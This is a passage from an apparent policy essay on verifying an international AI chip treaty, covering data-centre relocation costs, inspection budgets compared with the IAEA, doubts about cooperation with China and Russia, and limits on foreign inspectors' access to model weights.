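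The cost depends mainly on whether the chips have to move. On Bernstein's figures, everything outside the racks costs $12.7 billion for a 1 GW site. If the racks had to move to a new supervised site, the owner would lose most of that investment, and somebody would have to spend about the same again on the new building. Inspectors could avoid both costs by supervising large data centres in place and moving only the small groups of chips held elsewhere, which are much easier to transport and to hide.

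Inspection is cheap by comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, which also pays for much besides inspections. Chip owners and their customers would bear the larger cost, because they would lose whatever work the treaty banned.

None of the national security professionals whom Harris and Harris interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's reluctance to discuss its growing nuclear arsenal. They argue that an agreement would need technology that proves compliance without trust, such as chips that report how people use them and shut down on command, and they think such technology is years away.

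Supporters of a treaty can accept all of that and still argue that, if the technology is the obstacle, governments can pay to develop it now. Harris and Harris agree that a national project could develop it. Much of the work would overlap with SL5, since a treaty and SL5 both need chips that resist tampering and prove what software they run.

Foreign inspectors would themselves be a security problem, because a rival state could send spies among them. A treaty could limit them to counting chips, checking seals and reading usage records, without access to any weights. It might also make some of the expensive protection unnecessary. Anthropic's policy says that developers under a credible common safety regime would not have to protect their weights from one another, so they would need defences only against those who stayed outside it.
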